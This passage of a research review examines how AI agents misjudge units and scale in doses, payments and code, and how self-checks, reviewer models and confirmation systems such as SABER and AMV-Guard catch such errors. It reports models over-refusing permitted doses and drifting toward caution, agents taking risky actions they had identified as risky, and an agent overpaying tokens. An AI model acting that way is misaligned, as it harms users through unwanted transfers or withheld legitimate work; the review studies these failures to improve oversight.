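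One false alarm in the NHS study involved a patient prescribed both 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets of ramipril, a blood pressure drug. The model called this a duplication and recommended stopping the smaller tablet. But the doctor wanted a daily dose of 3.75 mg, and no single tablet contains that much. A check only for tenfold errors in the total dose would not have flagged this prescription. This is an argument for asking the model only about scale, rather than whether anything looks odd.

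The perfect detection rate in the same study is also questionable. The clinician saw the model's findings before judging each patient, which probably made agreement more likely. When Normand and colleagues reran the model on patients it had not flagged, it flagged them 37% of the time. The model also often noticed that something was wrong but still made mistakes. Its output was fully correct, including what to do about any problem, for only 130 of the 277 patients. Of the 178 failures the researchers identified, 25 were factual errors, and the rest came from misjudging the patient's situation or how the health service works.

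DoseBench shows that a model can easily look safe by approving few doses, even permitted ones. Qwen2.5-14B approved only 14% of prohibited doses, the lowest rate of the eight models, but it also failed to approve 78% of permitted ones. Kousar and colleagues then added a checklist to the prompt, reminding the models to check the strength, earlier doses, timing and missing information. All eight approved fewer prohibited doses with the checklist. GPT-5.4-mini stopped approving them altogether, but its overall accuracy fell from 62% to 31%, slightly below what it would have scored by answering yes to every question.

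Giving the models the official dosing limits raised accuracy for all eight, but six became worse at recognising when a question lacked the information needed to decide. For example, nobody can say whether a second tablet is safe without knowing when the person took the first.

### Would a model spot its own wrong dose?

A model's success at finding other people's mistakes is weak evidence that it would find its own. In the review studies, the researchers asked the model to look for problems, and many or all of the cases contained one, whereas an agent rarely treats its own work as likely to be wrong. The mistakes also didn't come from the model's own reasoning. A model that misreads 1.25 g as 1.25 mg while calculating a dose may well misread the label the same way when it checks the dose.

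Skill at calculating doesn't guarantee skill at reviewing, either. GPT-4o answered all nine of Levin and colleagues' questions correctly but caught only 73% of the mistakes in Abu-Farha and colleagues' English cases. The comparison is rough, because the questions were different and many of the mistakes weren't about doses, but it is a reason to be cautious about inferring one ability from the other.

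Wang and colleagues came closest to a direct test by having the model criticise its own answer and revise it up to five times. Unit errors fell from 204 to 46, fewer than with any other method. But the number of answers with missing values rose from 308 to 716, and accuracy on questions that use an equation fell from 8.3% to 6.8%. Some of the unit errors may have disappeared only because the model no longer reached the step of converting units. Larger models did slightly better, with GPT-4o gaining one to two percentage points, but no model gained more than four. All of these models are now old, and current ones may do better.

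A model's confidence doesn't seem to help much either. In DoseBench, the models were nearly as confident when wrong as when right. Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, saw the same problem at Amazon Pharmacy, where staff turn doctors' orders into instructions for patients. They trained one model on 1.5 million past instructions, and it wrote instructions for every order, with misleadingly high confidence on the difficult ones. They also built MEDIC, a system that stopped when its instructions conflicted with a medicines database or lacked something essential, such as how often to take the drug.

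The other model made about 42% fewer mistakes than MEDIC on the roughly 80% of orders that MEDIC handled. Over all 1,200 orders, it made about 1.5 times as many as MEDIC, because MEDIC left the hard cases to people. These counts include wrong frequencies and other errors as well as wrong doses. MEDIC was still the safer system because it compared its model's output with facts that the model hadn't produced.

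To test whether models can spot their own scale errors, researchers could collect doses that a model got wrong by a factor of ten. The same model would then check each dose twice, once in the original conversation and once in a new one that presents the dose as somebody else's. If the model caught many more errors in the new conversation, its earlier reasoning would be interfering with the check, and a fresh reviewer might be enough. If it missed the same errors both times, it would need information from elsewhere.

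## Can models keep track of units and compare quantities?

To compare two quantities, an agent has to know the unit of each and how the two units relate. Researchers have seen models write code with the wrong unit in engineering tasks. This is fairly direct evidence of scale errors, although nobody counted the errors by size. The evidence on how models compare quantities is indirect, because the models only answered questions.

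### When nobody states the unit

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *Enhancing Reasoning to Adapt Large Language Models for Domain-Specific Applications*, asked five models to draw chip layouts by writing Python code. The code had to use the gdspy library, which assumes that sizes are in micrometres. Wen and Zhang deliberately gave sizes in millimetres in most of the prompts for basic shapes, so the models had to remember the library's default and multiply by 1,000. They ran each of 25 tasks five times per model, and people graded the drawings.

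All five models made unit errors at least some of the time. Some ignored the requested unit, while others noticed it but assumed the wrong default. Models from different developers tended to make different assumptions. The table shows how each assumption affects a circle with a radius of 10 mm.

| Default unit the model assumes | Number it enters | Radius of the circle | Scale gap |
|---|---|---|---|
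| Micrometres (correct) | 10,000 | 10 millimetres | 0 |
| Millimetres (Llama models) | 10 | 10 micrometres | 3 |
| Nanometres (Claude, sometimes) | 10,000,000 | 10 metres | 3 |
| Metres (GPT-4o, occasionally) | 0.01 | 10 nanometres | 6 |

The code runs in every case and always draws a circle, so these are silent failures.

The Llama models sometimes identified the default unit correctly but still didn't convert. They treated the user's request for millimetres as a mistake, in comments like "not mm, as the GDSII format is in micrometers" (GDSII is a file format for chip layouts). This is arguably worse than failing to identify the default, because looking up the library's unit wouldn't have prevented the error. Only a check against the user's request could have caught it.

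Wen and Zhang also showed a model 20 answers from four models and asked it to produce a better one. This improved the results whichever of the four models they used for it. They credit the variety of perspectives with making the Llama models less stubborn. The models' different wrong defaults probably also helped, since answers that differ by a factor of a thousand are hard to overlook.

del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, saw unit errors in a much harder task. They gave an agent a problem from an international competition in spacecraft trajectory design, which was to plan a fleet of ships that mine asteroids and bring the material back to Earth. The agent wrote code, ran it, read the error messages and tried again. It never produced a valid solution.

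The researchers reviewed more than 600 iterations by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that inconsistent units and coordinate systems were the most widespread source of error. The model mixed kilometres with metres, a scale gap of 3 orders of magnitude, and days with seconds, a gap of 4.9. It often combined units from the problem statement with the different defaults of a software library. It made these errors even though its instructions included a warning about keeping units consistent across libraries.

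The model also misread the symptoms of unit errors. One of its tools was a Lambert solver, a program that finds an orbit between two points for a given travel time. When the model entered distances in astronomical units instead of kilometres, the solver found no orbit. The model often took this as a reason to search a wider range of launch dates, which couldn't help. One astronomical unit is about 150 million kilometres, so the distances were too small by more than eight orders of magnitude. Printing them would have made this obvious, but the model rarely printed its variables.

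It's hard to say how many of these errors were about scale, because del Campo and colleagues don't report how many fell into each category. Mixing up coordinate systems can put a spacecraft in the wrong place without changing any quantity by a factor of ten. The researchers also analysed only one model's errors.

### Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

In these tasks, models had to handle units while also writing code and solving a design problem. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) studied comparison on its own. They asked seven small open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The questions covered lengths and masses in metric units, imperial lengths, and mixtures of the two systems.

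The researchers measured how far apart two quantities are with what they call the Quantity Margin:

Quantity Margin = log₁₀ r₁ − log₁₀ r₂ + log₁₀ s₁ − log₁₀ s₂

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers, and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units relative to a base unit. With metres as the base, a centimetre has size 0.01 and a metre has size 1, so the example works out as follows:

log₁₀ 110 − log₁₀ 1.2 + log₁₀ 0.01 − log₁₀ 1 ≈ 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04

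The result is negative and close to zero, so the second quantity is slightly larger. The absolute value of the Quantity Margin is the scale gap.

Accuracy depended heavily on this margin. The paper gives exact figures for one set of questions, apparently asked of the smallest model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The ranges in the table cover both cases where the first quantity was larger and cases where the second was.

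| Larger quantity divided by smaller | Scale gap | Accuracy when writing out the answer | Accuracy when choosing A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.6 | 0 to 0.2 | 75–79% | 79–82% |
| 1.6 to 3.2 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 87–88% | 91–93% |
| 3.2 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | 92–93% | 97–99% |
| 10 to 100 | 1 to 2 | 100% | 100% |

The other models showed the same pattern, with some differences in overall accuracy. Questions that mixed metric and imperial units tended to be harder. Qwen3-4B-Base usually did slightly better when the question spelled out "centimeter" than when it used "cm".

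A misplaced decimal point makes a quantity wrong by exactly a factor of ten, which is the boundary between the last two rows, and the paper doesn't report accuracy at that point. The 100% is also rounded. The main experiment had about 277 questions in each range and direction, and if the same is true here, the model made at most one mistake in each direction. Its true error rate could still be a few in a thousand, so an agent that makes thousands of payments could get several of them wrong.

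### Adding up cues instead of converting

To decide whether 1.2 m or 110 cm is longer, most people would convert 1.2 m to 120 cm. Sasaki and colleagues argue that the models' behaviour better fits a cruder method, in which a model weighs separate cues from the numbers and the units. The number 110 is larger than 1.2, which favours 110 cm, but a metre is longer than a centimetre, which favours 1.2 m. The model's answer would depend on which cue has more weight.

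This method works well when both cues point to the same quantity, as with 300 m and 2 cm, but it can fail when they conflict. If the question becomes 130 cm or 1.2 m, the first number is still larger and the second unit is still larger, but the first quantity is now the right answer. A model that used only those two facts would answer both questions the same way and get one wrong.

To test this idea, the researchers built surrogate models, simple formulas that predict how strongly the language model prefers one answer to the other. They fitted each formula to 20,000 comparisons and tested it on 5,000 new ones. The table shows the share of the variation in preferences that each formula explained for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. Close comparisons have a gap of at most 0.2, meaning the larger quantity is no more than 1.6 times the smaller.

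| What the formula uses | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The Quantity Margin | 69% | 2% |
| The size of each quantity on a common scale | 69% | 4% |
| The exact differences between the numbers and between the units, on a log scale | 71% | 6% |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |
| Roughly how much larger the number and the unit are | 84% | 75% |
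| All the partial cues the researchers tried | 89% | 69% |

In close comparisons, two binary facts, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explain about three quarters of the model's preferences, while the Quantity Margin, which determines the right answer, explains almost none.

The contrast is smaller over the full range of comparisons. The formulas in the table are linear, so they can't easily represent a preference that rises steeply near zero and then levels off. When Sasaki and colleagues allowed for an S-shaped relationship, the Quantity Margin explained 83% of the variation over all comparisons, slightly more than the 82% explained by the number and unit differences. In close comparisons, it still explained only 9%, compared with 73% for the number and unit differences. The evidence for separate cues therefore comes mainly from quantities that are nearly equal. For the large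 gaps that matter in a scale check, the two accounts predict much the same behaviour.

The results also vary by type of unit. When questions mixed metric and imperial lengths, the two yes-or-no cues explained none of the variation in close comparisons, and the rough sizes of the differences explained only 30%. Perhaps these cues are less useful when the ratio between the units is less familiar, as with yards and metres.

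A formula can predict a model's answers without describing how the model reaches them, so the researchers also changed the model's internal activations, the values it computes while processing a question. They looked for one part that carried the difference between the numbers and another that carried the difference between the units. They replaced each part with the corresponding part from a different question and checked whether the answer changed as expected.

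For example, suppose the original question compares 3 m with 2 cm, so the answer is 3 m. The researchers could take the number difference from "50 cm or 5 cm", where the first number is ten times larger, and the unit difference from "4 mm or 4 m", where the first unit is a thousand times smaller. Together these give a margin of 1 − 3 = −2. If the two parts encode these differences, as the researchers think, the model should now answer 2 cm.

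In Qwen3-4B-Base, swapping the parts of the activations that represent the number and unit differences produced the predicted answer about 89% of the time, averaged over three layers, where chance would give 50%. Swapping the parts that represent the two quantities' sizes on a common scale did so 81% of the time, and swapping arbitrary parts did so about half the time. The number and unit differences therefore do seem to influence the answer, and swapping them controlled it better than the alternatives did.

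But 81% is far above chance, which suggests that the model has some information about each quantity's overall size. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that rough cues and exact conversion may coexist in the same model, and that they can't identify the model's algorithm with their methods. These models may therefore be able to convert units.

### Would these models notice a scale error?

The results are fairly encouraging for scale checks, because scale errors have a gap of about 1 or more, and even a small model was almost always right at that size. It didn't need to convert exactly to see that 5,000 mg is more than 0.5 g. Many questions in this range probably also had conflicting cues, as this one does, so the high accuracy is unlikely to come only from easy cases.

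A scale check depends on how far apart two quantities are, not just which is larger. Knowing that 5,000 mg is more than 0.5 g doesn't tell an agent whether the difference is 2% or tenfold, and only the second is a scale error. The agent also has to recognise when two quantities are the same. If a doctor orders 0.5 g and the agent enters 500 mg, the action is correct, but the larger number suggests a larger dose while the smaller unit suggests a smaller one, and the two cues cancel exactly. Models were least reliable when the cues came close to cancelling. A model that relied on rough cues might therefore catch most real errors but also raise false alarms about correct actions in a different unit. The study didn't test this, because none of its questions were about whether two quantities were equal or how far apart they were.

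The models also had unusually favourable conditions, because they were told to compare two quantities and given both units. An agent making a payment has to decide for itself to compare the quantities, and one of the units may be missing. In Wen and Zhang's tasks, a model that assumed gdspy used millimetres would have compared 10 mm with 10 mm and found no problem, however good it was at comparing.

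Letting the model write out the conversion is an easy improvement. Sasaki and colleagues looked at some answers from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model of the same size that reasons before it answers. Asked to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it converted 4.597 cm to 45.97 mm and correctly chose 46.431 mm. When the quantities were far apart, it sometimes also wrote that one was obviously larger. The paper shows only a few of these answers and doesn't report the model's accuracy, but a program or a person can at least check a written conversion.

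### Do stronger models outgrow the problem?

All of these models are weaker than current ones, so unit errors may disappear as models improve. *CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) seems to suggest that they were already rare in 2025. It tested 18 models on 520 graduate-level questions about the physics of solids and liquids, and the best model, Grok 4, got about 29% right. The researchers then used GPT-4o to sort the other 17 models' mistakes into eight categories. GPT-4o classified between 0 and 6 of each model's roughly 300 to 460 errors as unit or dimension errors. The published counts add up to 49 unit errors out of nearly 6,500, or less than 1%.

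This seems to contradict del Campo and colleagues, who found that unit and coordinate errors were the most pervasive. Labelling may partly explain the difference, because GPT-4o could have classified a unit mistake as an error in mathematics or physical concepts. Wang and colleagues themselves mention unit handling as a common problem in answers that were nearly right. Some questions also ask for a symbolic formula, which may need no unit conversion.

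The kind of task probably matters more. A physics question normally states its units, whereas the trajectory agent had to combine several pieces of software, each with its own defaults. The chip-layout models had the same difficulty even though multiplying by 1,000 is trivial. If so, models have more trouble finding out which unit a tool expects than converting units. *From Scores to Steps* offers some support, since it found that writing code removed most of a model's arithmetic errors in medical calculations but few of its unit errors.

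None of these studies shows unit errors steadily declining as models improve. In *CMPhysBench*, GPT-4o and the much stronger o3 each made four unit errors, and with counts this low, the differences between models are mostly noise. In the trajectory study, the average plan-quality score rose from 9.3 out of 26 for GPT-4 Turbo to 21.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but del Campo and colleagues didn't compare how often the models mixed up units. Sasaki and colleagues' largest model had eight times as many parameters as their smallest, but it still did worse at comparing close quantities than distant ones.

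Current models would probably make few mistakes on a question like "110 cm or 1.2 m?", especially if they can reason before answering. They should also have learned the defaults of more software libraries than earlier models did. But no model can work out from general knowledge how many decimals a new token has, or whether a company's private payment tool takes dollars or cents. A stronger model could do better on these only by recognizing that it lacks the information and looking it up.

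A developer can also build the lookup into the agent, so that it doesn't depend on the model noticing that it's needed. Cheng, Zhang and He (2026) did this in *AI Buckingham* for an agent that searches experimental data for physical laws. A small model, GPT-5 mini, first reads a description of the problem and proposes the dimensions of each quantity, meaning how it is built from basics such as length, mass and time (speed, for example, is length divided by time). The system then compares these dimensions with those listed for the quantity in a reference collection of 247 entries. If they conflict, the model has to revise its proposal, up to twice by default. The calculation starts only once the system has accepted the dimensions.

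The search uses the quantity's name and meaning but leaves out the dimensions the model proposed. This is sensible, because including them might favour entries that agreed with the model's guess.

However, a dimension check can't catch most of the errors in this section. A model that confuses metres with kilometres, or milligrams with micrograms, still has the right dimensions. The check would be better at catching errors like Moonwell's missing multiplication. To catch scale errors, Cheng and colleagues' reference collection would also need to include the unit each tool expects, such as micrometres for gdspy or the number of decimals for a particular token.

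## Why do agents act against what they know, and does a prompt to check first help?

Some of the Llama models that drew chip layouts identified the right default unit but still didn't convert to it. This looks like a knowing-doing gap, in which a model gives the right answer when asked but doesn't act on it. The gap matters for scale checks because an agent may answer that it should check a large payment and then not check it.

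Researchers have measured the gap between what agents know and what they do in tests with risky commands, poker hands and tool choices, and have tried several ways of making agents check before acting. None of these studies counted scale errors, so all the evidence is indirect.

### Knowing about a risk and avoiding it

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, compared what nine models knew about risks with what they did. They used ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model simulates the tools, so no real files or money are at stake. They collected 328 runs in which an agent had done something risky, such as deleting files from a full disk without finding out whether they were important. They then turned each run into three tests:

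- **Knowledge.** The model reads a short, general description of the situation and the action, and answers whether the action is risky.
- **Identification.** The model reads the full record of the run, including the tool calls and their results, and answers the same question.
- **Execution.** The model takes over the run just before the risky action and decides what to do. Another model scores its safety from 0 to 3, and only a 3 passes.

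The table shows pass rates for six of the models. The last two columns repeat the execution test with two remedies.

| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | Execution with a safety prompt | Execution with a separate check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% | 49.1% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
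| GPT-4o-mini | 99.4% | 82.0% | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

Every model identified almost all the risks, but none acted safely in more than about a quarter of cases without help. The gap between identifying a risk and avoiding it was no smaller for more capable models. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, did no better than the others until it got a safety prompt.

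The real gap is probably smaller than the measured one. Every case contained a risk, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% on the first two tests. The execution test also used situations in which agents had already acted riskily, so its pass rates will be lower than in ordinary work. All of these models are also old now.

Tests of the remedies are more informative because they compare the same models on the same test. A safety prompt, which adds guidelines to the agent's instructions, raised the average pass rate from 14% to 45% across the eight models that received it. With a separate check, the average was 69%. In this check, a second copy of the same model summarises the situation in general terms and reviews the proposed action. If the action looks risky, the copy criticises it and the agent tries again. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, one round of criticism brought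 most of the benefit. With the check, the agents' helpfulness scores were mostly about the same as with the prompt alone.

The summary helps because models recognise risks more easily in a general description. In one example, an agent was about to send someone's financial data. Without a summary, the reviewer questioned the date range, but with one it noticed that the user hadn't agreed to share the data. A summary could make a scale check worse, though. "The agent pays the supplier's invoice" sounds fine whether the amount is $300 or $400,000, so the summary would have to keep the number and its unit.

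### Ignoring a conclusion or drawing the wrong one

An agent that acts against what it knows might reach the right decision and then do something else, or it might reach the wrong decision from the right facts. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) separated these two failures by having models play poker.

Before each move, the model wrote down its estimated chance of winning, the pot odds, a rule and a decision. The pot odds are the amount needed to call (match the current bet) divided by the size of the pot after calling. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and call otherwise.

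The models nearly always made the move they had decided on. Their moves contradicted their stated decisions in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When Wang had a program guess the decision from ordinary prose, the rate appeared to be 22–26% for Gemini and Haiku, mainly because the prose mentioned several possible moves.

More errors occurred in going from the numbers to the decision. Haiku contradicted its own numbers and rule in 11.3% of decisions, and DeepSeek did so in 3.1%. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 0.42 chance of winning against pot odds of 0.167. Its rule clearly required a raise, but it called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Almost all of Haiku's departures from the rule were toward caution. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically reduced them from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8% in a separate run.

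An agent could make the same mistake in a scale check. It might correctly write "expected 25 tokens, sending 25,000, gap of 3" and then go ahead because the supplier might have several unpaid invoices. It's hard to predict whether such errors would more often make agents stop or go ahead. Haiku's caution might make it stop too often, but an agent might also treat finishing the task as the safe option. A developer can avoid the problem by having the agent write the two quantities in fixed fields and a program calculate the gap and apply the rule.

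### Knowing when to look something up

A scale check often requires a lookup, such as a query for a token's decimals. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied whether models use tools when they need them in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They gave four small models 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator and 817 factual questions with a search tool. They counted a tool as necessary if the model got the question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it.

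By this standard, the models made the wrong choice on 27–54% of the arithmetic problems and 31–42% of the factual questions. Llama 3.2 3B skipped a calculator it needed on 39% of the arithmetic problems, while Qwen3-8B used one it didn't need on 38%.

To find the cause, Cheng and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model needed the tool. In the two models they traced, the probe was usually right even when the model chose wrongly. They conclude that the models mostly recognise the need for a tool but fail to act on it. This often happened even when the probe's signal was strong, so a rule that stops the agent only when confidence is low might miss many such errors. When the researchers used the probe's predictions in place of the model's own choices, Qwen3-8B's wrong choices on arithmetic fell from 42% to 9%.

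The probe doesn't prove that the models knew they needed a tool. It may partly pick up features such as the length of a sum, which are present in the activations whether or not the model uses them to judge its own ability. The researchers acknowledge that this part of their evidence is only correlational.

When the models were asked before starting whether they needed a tool, their actions mostly matched their answers. In six of the eight combinations of model and dataset, the two disagreed less than 15% of the time. But the answers were a poor indication of whether the models needed a tool, and Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" for every factual question.

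The wording of a prompt therefore matters. If the prompt tells the agent to ask itself "Do I need to look up this token's decimals?", the agent may wrongly answer no and stick to that answer. An instruction to look up the decimals before every transfer doesn't leave that choice to the agent.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, ran a similar comparison on 18 mostly larger models, including GPT-5.5. Each model first named the tools a task needed, without using any, and then attempted the task freely. The table shows how often each of three models, tested with and without reasoning, named the right tools but didn't act accordingly.

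| Model | Every part needs a tool | Some parts need a tool | No part needs a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 43.9% → 4.3% | 3.8% → 4.2% | 1.8% → 19.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8.4% → 6.8% | 12.0% → 12.2% | 27.1% → 27.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.3% → 6.1% | 0.8% → 13.4% | 23.1% → 42.0% |

Reasoning narrowed the gap when every part of the task needed a tool, and by a lot for Qwen3-235B. On the other tasks, it left the gap about the same or widened it. The gap widened partly because models named the right tools more often, which gave them more chances to fail to use those tools. For example, the share of mixed tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got wrong at both stages fell from 92% to 50%.

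If the agent has to do a lookup every time, a scale check is most like the tasks in the first column, so reasoning should help. The errors in the last column are unnecessary tool calls, which matter less here because an extra balance check takes only a moment, while skipping the check can empty the wallet.

### Does the written reasoning control the action?

A written scale check helps only if it affects what the agent does next. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested whether reasoning has this effect by replacing an agent's reasoning with reasoning about a slightly different situation.

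The agent had to move unlocked log files into an archive without touching locked ones. At the start, it saw which files were locked. Each later message named a file whose lock had changed but didn't give its new state, so the agent had to work that out from the history. The main tests used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B.

The models broke the rule about locks much less often when they reasoned before each action. The share of attempts to move or delete a file that broke the rule fell from 22.8% to about 2% for Qwen3-8B, and from 15.2% to about 4% for Qwen3.5-9B.

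The researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. When Qwen3-8B saw the locked version and reasoned for itself, it did not move the file in any of 114 pairs. When the researchers gave it the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. Qwen3.5-9B did the same in 41 of 104 pairs. When the researchers kept the reasoning fixed and swapped the history, whether the model moved the file changed in at most two pairs.

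This suggests that an agent will usually act on what it has just written, which is encouraging for written checks. But it will also act on a check that reaches the wrong answer, even when the correct information is elsewhere in its prompt. In a harder version, where the file's lock changed once before the decision, a swap still redirected Qwen3-8B but made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B.

An agent's action seems to depend more on the plan in its reasoning than on the facts it states there. When the researchers edited only the statements about whether the file was locked, the action changed in just one pair. An agent that writes "this is 25,000 tokens" may therefore still send them if its plan is still to pay now. A scale check should end with an explicit decision to proceed, recalculate or ask.

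### Checking only before actions that change something

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a system that adds checks while the agent runs, without retraining the model. They first studied failures on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle airline and retail requests from a simulated customer. Each mutating action (one that changes data) above or below the number in a correct solution cut the odds of success by 55–96%, depending on the model and the type of task, compared with 1–19% for actions that only read information.

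Part of this contrast is built into the benchmark, where success depends largely on the final state of a database that only mutating actions can change. The comparison also leaves out the values in each action, so a payment of the wrong size would not count as a deviation. Still, checking only mutating actions is a sensible way to limit the work, because they made up just 14–18% of the steps.

SABER uses a main model to choose actions and an auxiliary model to supervise them. It works as follows:

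1. The main model proposes an action, such as cancelling a flight.
2. The auxiliary model decides whether the action is mutating. If it only reads information, it runs immediately.
3. Before a mutating action, the auxiliary model adds a short reminder of the relevant rules to the main model's reasoning, for example that customers can't change basic economy tickets.
4. It also describes the proposed action in plain language and asks the user to confirm it.
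5. The main model reads the user's reply and either carries out the action or revises it.

These confirmations make the conversation longer, so SABER also summarises it in blocks and retrieves only the ones relevant to the current request.

Cuadron and colleagues found many errors in τ-bench's own answers, including one in which the agent pays compensation that the airline's policy forbids. The table shows the share of tasks completed on their corrected version, without and with SABER.

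| Tasks | Qwen3-235B Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 58.5% → 78.2% | 78.9% → 82.0% | 72.1% → 80.3% |
| Retail | 66.9% → 77.7% | 81.4% → 83.0% | 82.3% → 81.0% |

The weakest model gained the most, and Claude did slightly worse on retail. The smaller differences may be noise, since the original airline set has only 50 tasks and each score is an average of three runs.

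The reminder is the closest thing here to a prompt to check first. On its own, it raised Qwen's score from 58% to 68% on the airline tasks and from 67% to 81% on the retail tasks, though the summarising may account for some of the gain. Confirmation alone had about the same effect. Using both raised the airline score to 79%, but the retail score was slightly lower with both than with either one alone.

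The main drawback is that the agent interrupts the user about once every six turns. This is probably a bigger problem in real use than in the benchmark, where another model, Claude Sonnet 4, played the customer. Real people may start to approve requests without reading them, just as they start to ignore an alarm that is often false.

SABER could also miss a scale error in two ways. First, the auxiliary model has to explain the tool call to the user, and if it uses the wrong number of decimals, it may describe 25,000 tokens as 25. Second, after the user replies, the main model generates a new action, which SABER runs without checking again. The user could approve 25 tokens and the model could then send 25,000. To prevent this second error, the software should run exactly the call that the user approved.

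Cuadron and colleagues suggest that training could eventually build such checks into the model itself. One possible way to do this is reinforcement learning that teaches agents to act on their beliefs.

### When is a remembered fact safe enough to act on?

An agent that checks before every mutating action must still decide which facts to check. It may be relying on a remembered address, balance and exchange rate at once, and each lookup takes time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that whether to check a remembered fact depends on the action as well as the memory. An agent can reasonably use a sixty-day-old address to send routine printed documents, but should confirm it before sending something valuable.

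Wang and colleagues' central idea is that a check is worth its cost only if the result could change what the agent does. Suppose an agent remembers that a token has 6 decimals, with a 2% chance of being wrong. Declining to act costs $10 in inconvenience, while a check costs 10 cents and is right 99% of the time. Under their formula, the best choice depends on how much the agent would lose by acting on a false memory.

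| Loss if the memory is wrong | Best choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 dollars | Act without checking | The expected loss is under 40 cents, less than checking costs once wrong results are included |
| 20 to about 48,000 dollars | Check, and act if the result agrees | The check removes most of the risk cheaply |
| Over about 48,000 dollars | Decline without checking | Even if the check agrees, a 0.02% chance of error remains, which is too much at these stakes |

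The result in the last row follows from the agent having only one imperfect check. With a more reliable source, it could act at higher stakes.

This rule has a serious weakness when applied to scale errors, because the agent may misjudge the stakes for the same reason it misjudges the amount. Lobstar Wilde thought it was giving away about 300 dollars, so a rule based on its own estimate would have treated the transfer as small. The rule would be safer if it used the largest possible loss, such as the wallet's entire balance.

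Wang and colleagues built a system called AMV-Guard around this idea. It first lists the facts that the proposed action depends on and estimates how likely each one is to be wrong, using features such as its age, source, agreement with other memories and the model's stated confidence. It then runs the available check it expects to be most useful, updates its estimates and repeats. When no remaining check is worth running, it allows the action or declines it. If a check shows that a necessary fact is false, the agent has to make a new plan.

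The researchers tested AMV-Guard in two simulated environments, ToolSandbox and AppWorld. The table compares it with never checking and with checking everything. The third column gives the average cost of the checks in the study's own units.

| Environment and policy | Harmful actions allowed | Cost of checks | Tasks completed | Cases where an approved action ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, never check | 66.7% | 0 | 68.2% | 100% |
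| ToolSandbox, check everything | 23.7% | 1.98 | 74.6% | 62.7% |
| ToolSandbox, AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 73.9% | 44.2% |
| AppWorld, never check | 18.9% | 0 | 35.5% | 100% |
| AppWorld, check everything | 6.3% | 5.60 | 11.0% | 37.4% |
| AppWorld, AMV-Guard | 7.9% | 2.09 | 28.0% | 57.4% |

When the agent checked everything in ToolSandbox, almost a quarter of cases still ended in a harmful action, probably because some facts had no available check and some checks gave unreliable answers. In AppWorld, checking everything led to slightly fewer harmful actions than AMV-Guard, but task completion fell to 11%, and the agent carried out only 55% of the actions that would have been safe.

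AMV-Guard's 0% in ToolSandbox is less impressive than it looks. An approved action ran in only 44% of cases, though the agent settled many of the others without needing one. The 0% also excludes cases where the proposed action was wrong for reasons other than a false memory. With those included, 7% of cases ended in harm. If an agent remembered the decimals correctly but added three zeros to the amount, that case would be excluded, so a memory check can't replace comparing the action with the user's request.

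The system can also check only the facts it lists, so it could easily miss an unstated assumption, such as Lobstar Wilde's belief that all its tokens came from its latest purchase.

### Won't a model that checks itself repeat its mistake?

Whether a model repeats its mistake when it checks its work depends on what caused the mistake. Tang and colleagues' reviewer was the same model as the agent, yet it prevented many risky actions because the model already had the relevant knowledge and hadn't used it. But an agent that believes a token has 18 decimals when it has 6 will keep getting the same wrong answer, however often it reviews its calculation.

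Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment shows that rereading old conclusions can mislead an agent. They chose cases in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then announced a change that locked the file. When Qwen3-8B acted without new reasoning, it broke the rule against moving locked files in 31 of 75 cases if the researchers had kept its notes, and in 10 if they had removed them.

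Fresh reasoning reduced the 31 errors to 21. In all 21, the same file had also changed earlier, and the model may have confused the two announcements. Numbering the announcements halved the errors in a rerun, from 26 to 13. Working from the original evidence and showing when each piece arrived therefore helps, but a model can still misread the evidence in front of it.

Receiving correct, up-to-date information isn't always enough, either, because the agent also needs to reason about it. In another test, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B an accurate table of every lock just before it acted. The share of its attempts that broke the rule fell from 49% to 32%, whereas its own reasoning brought the share down to 6%.

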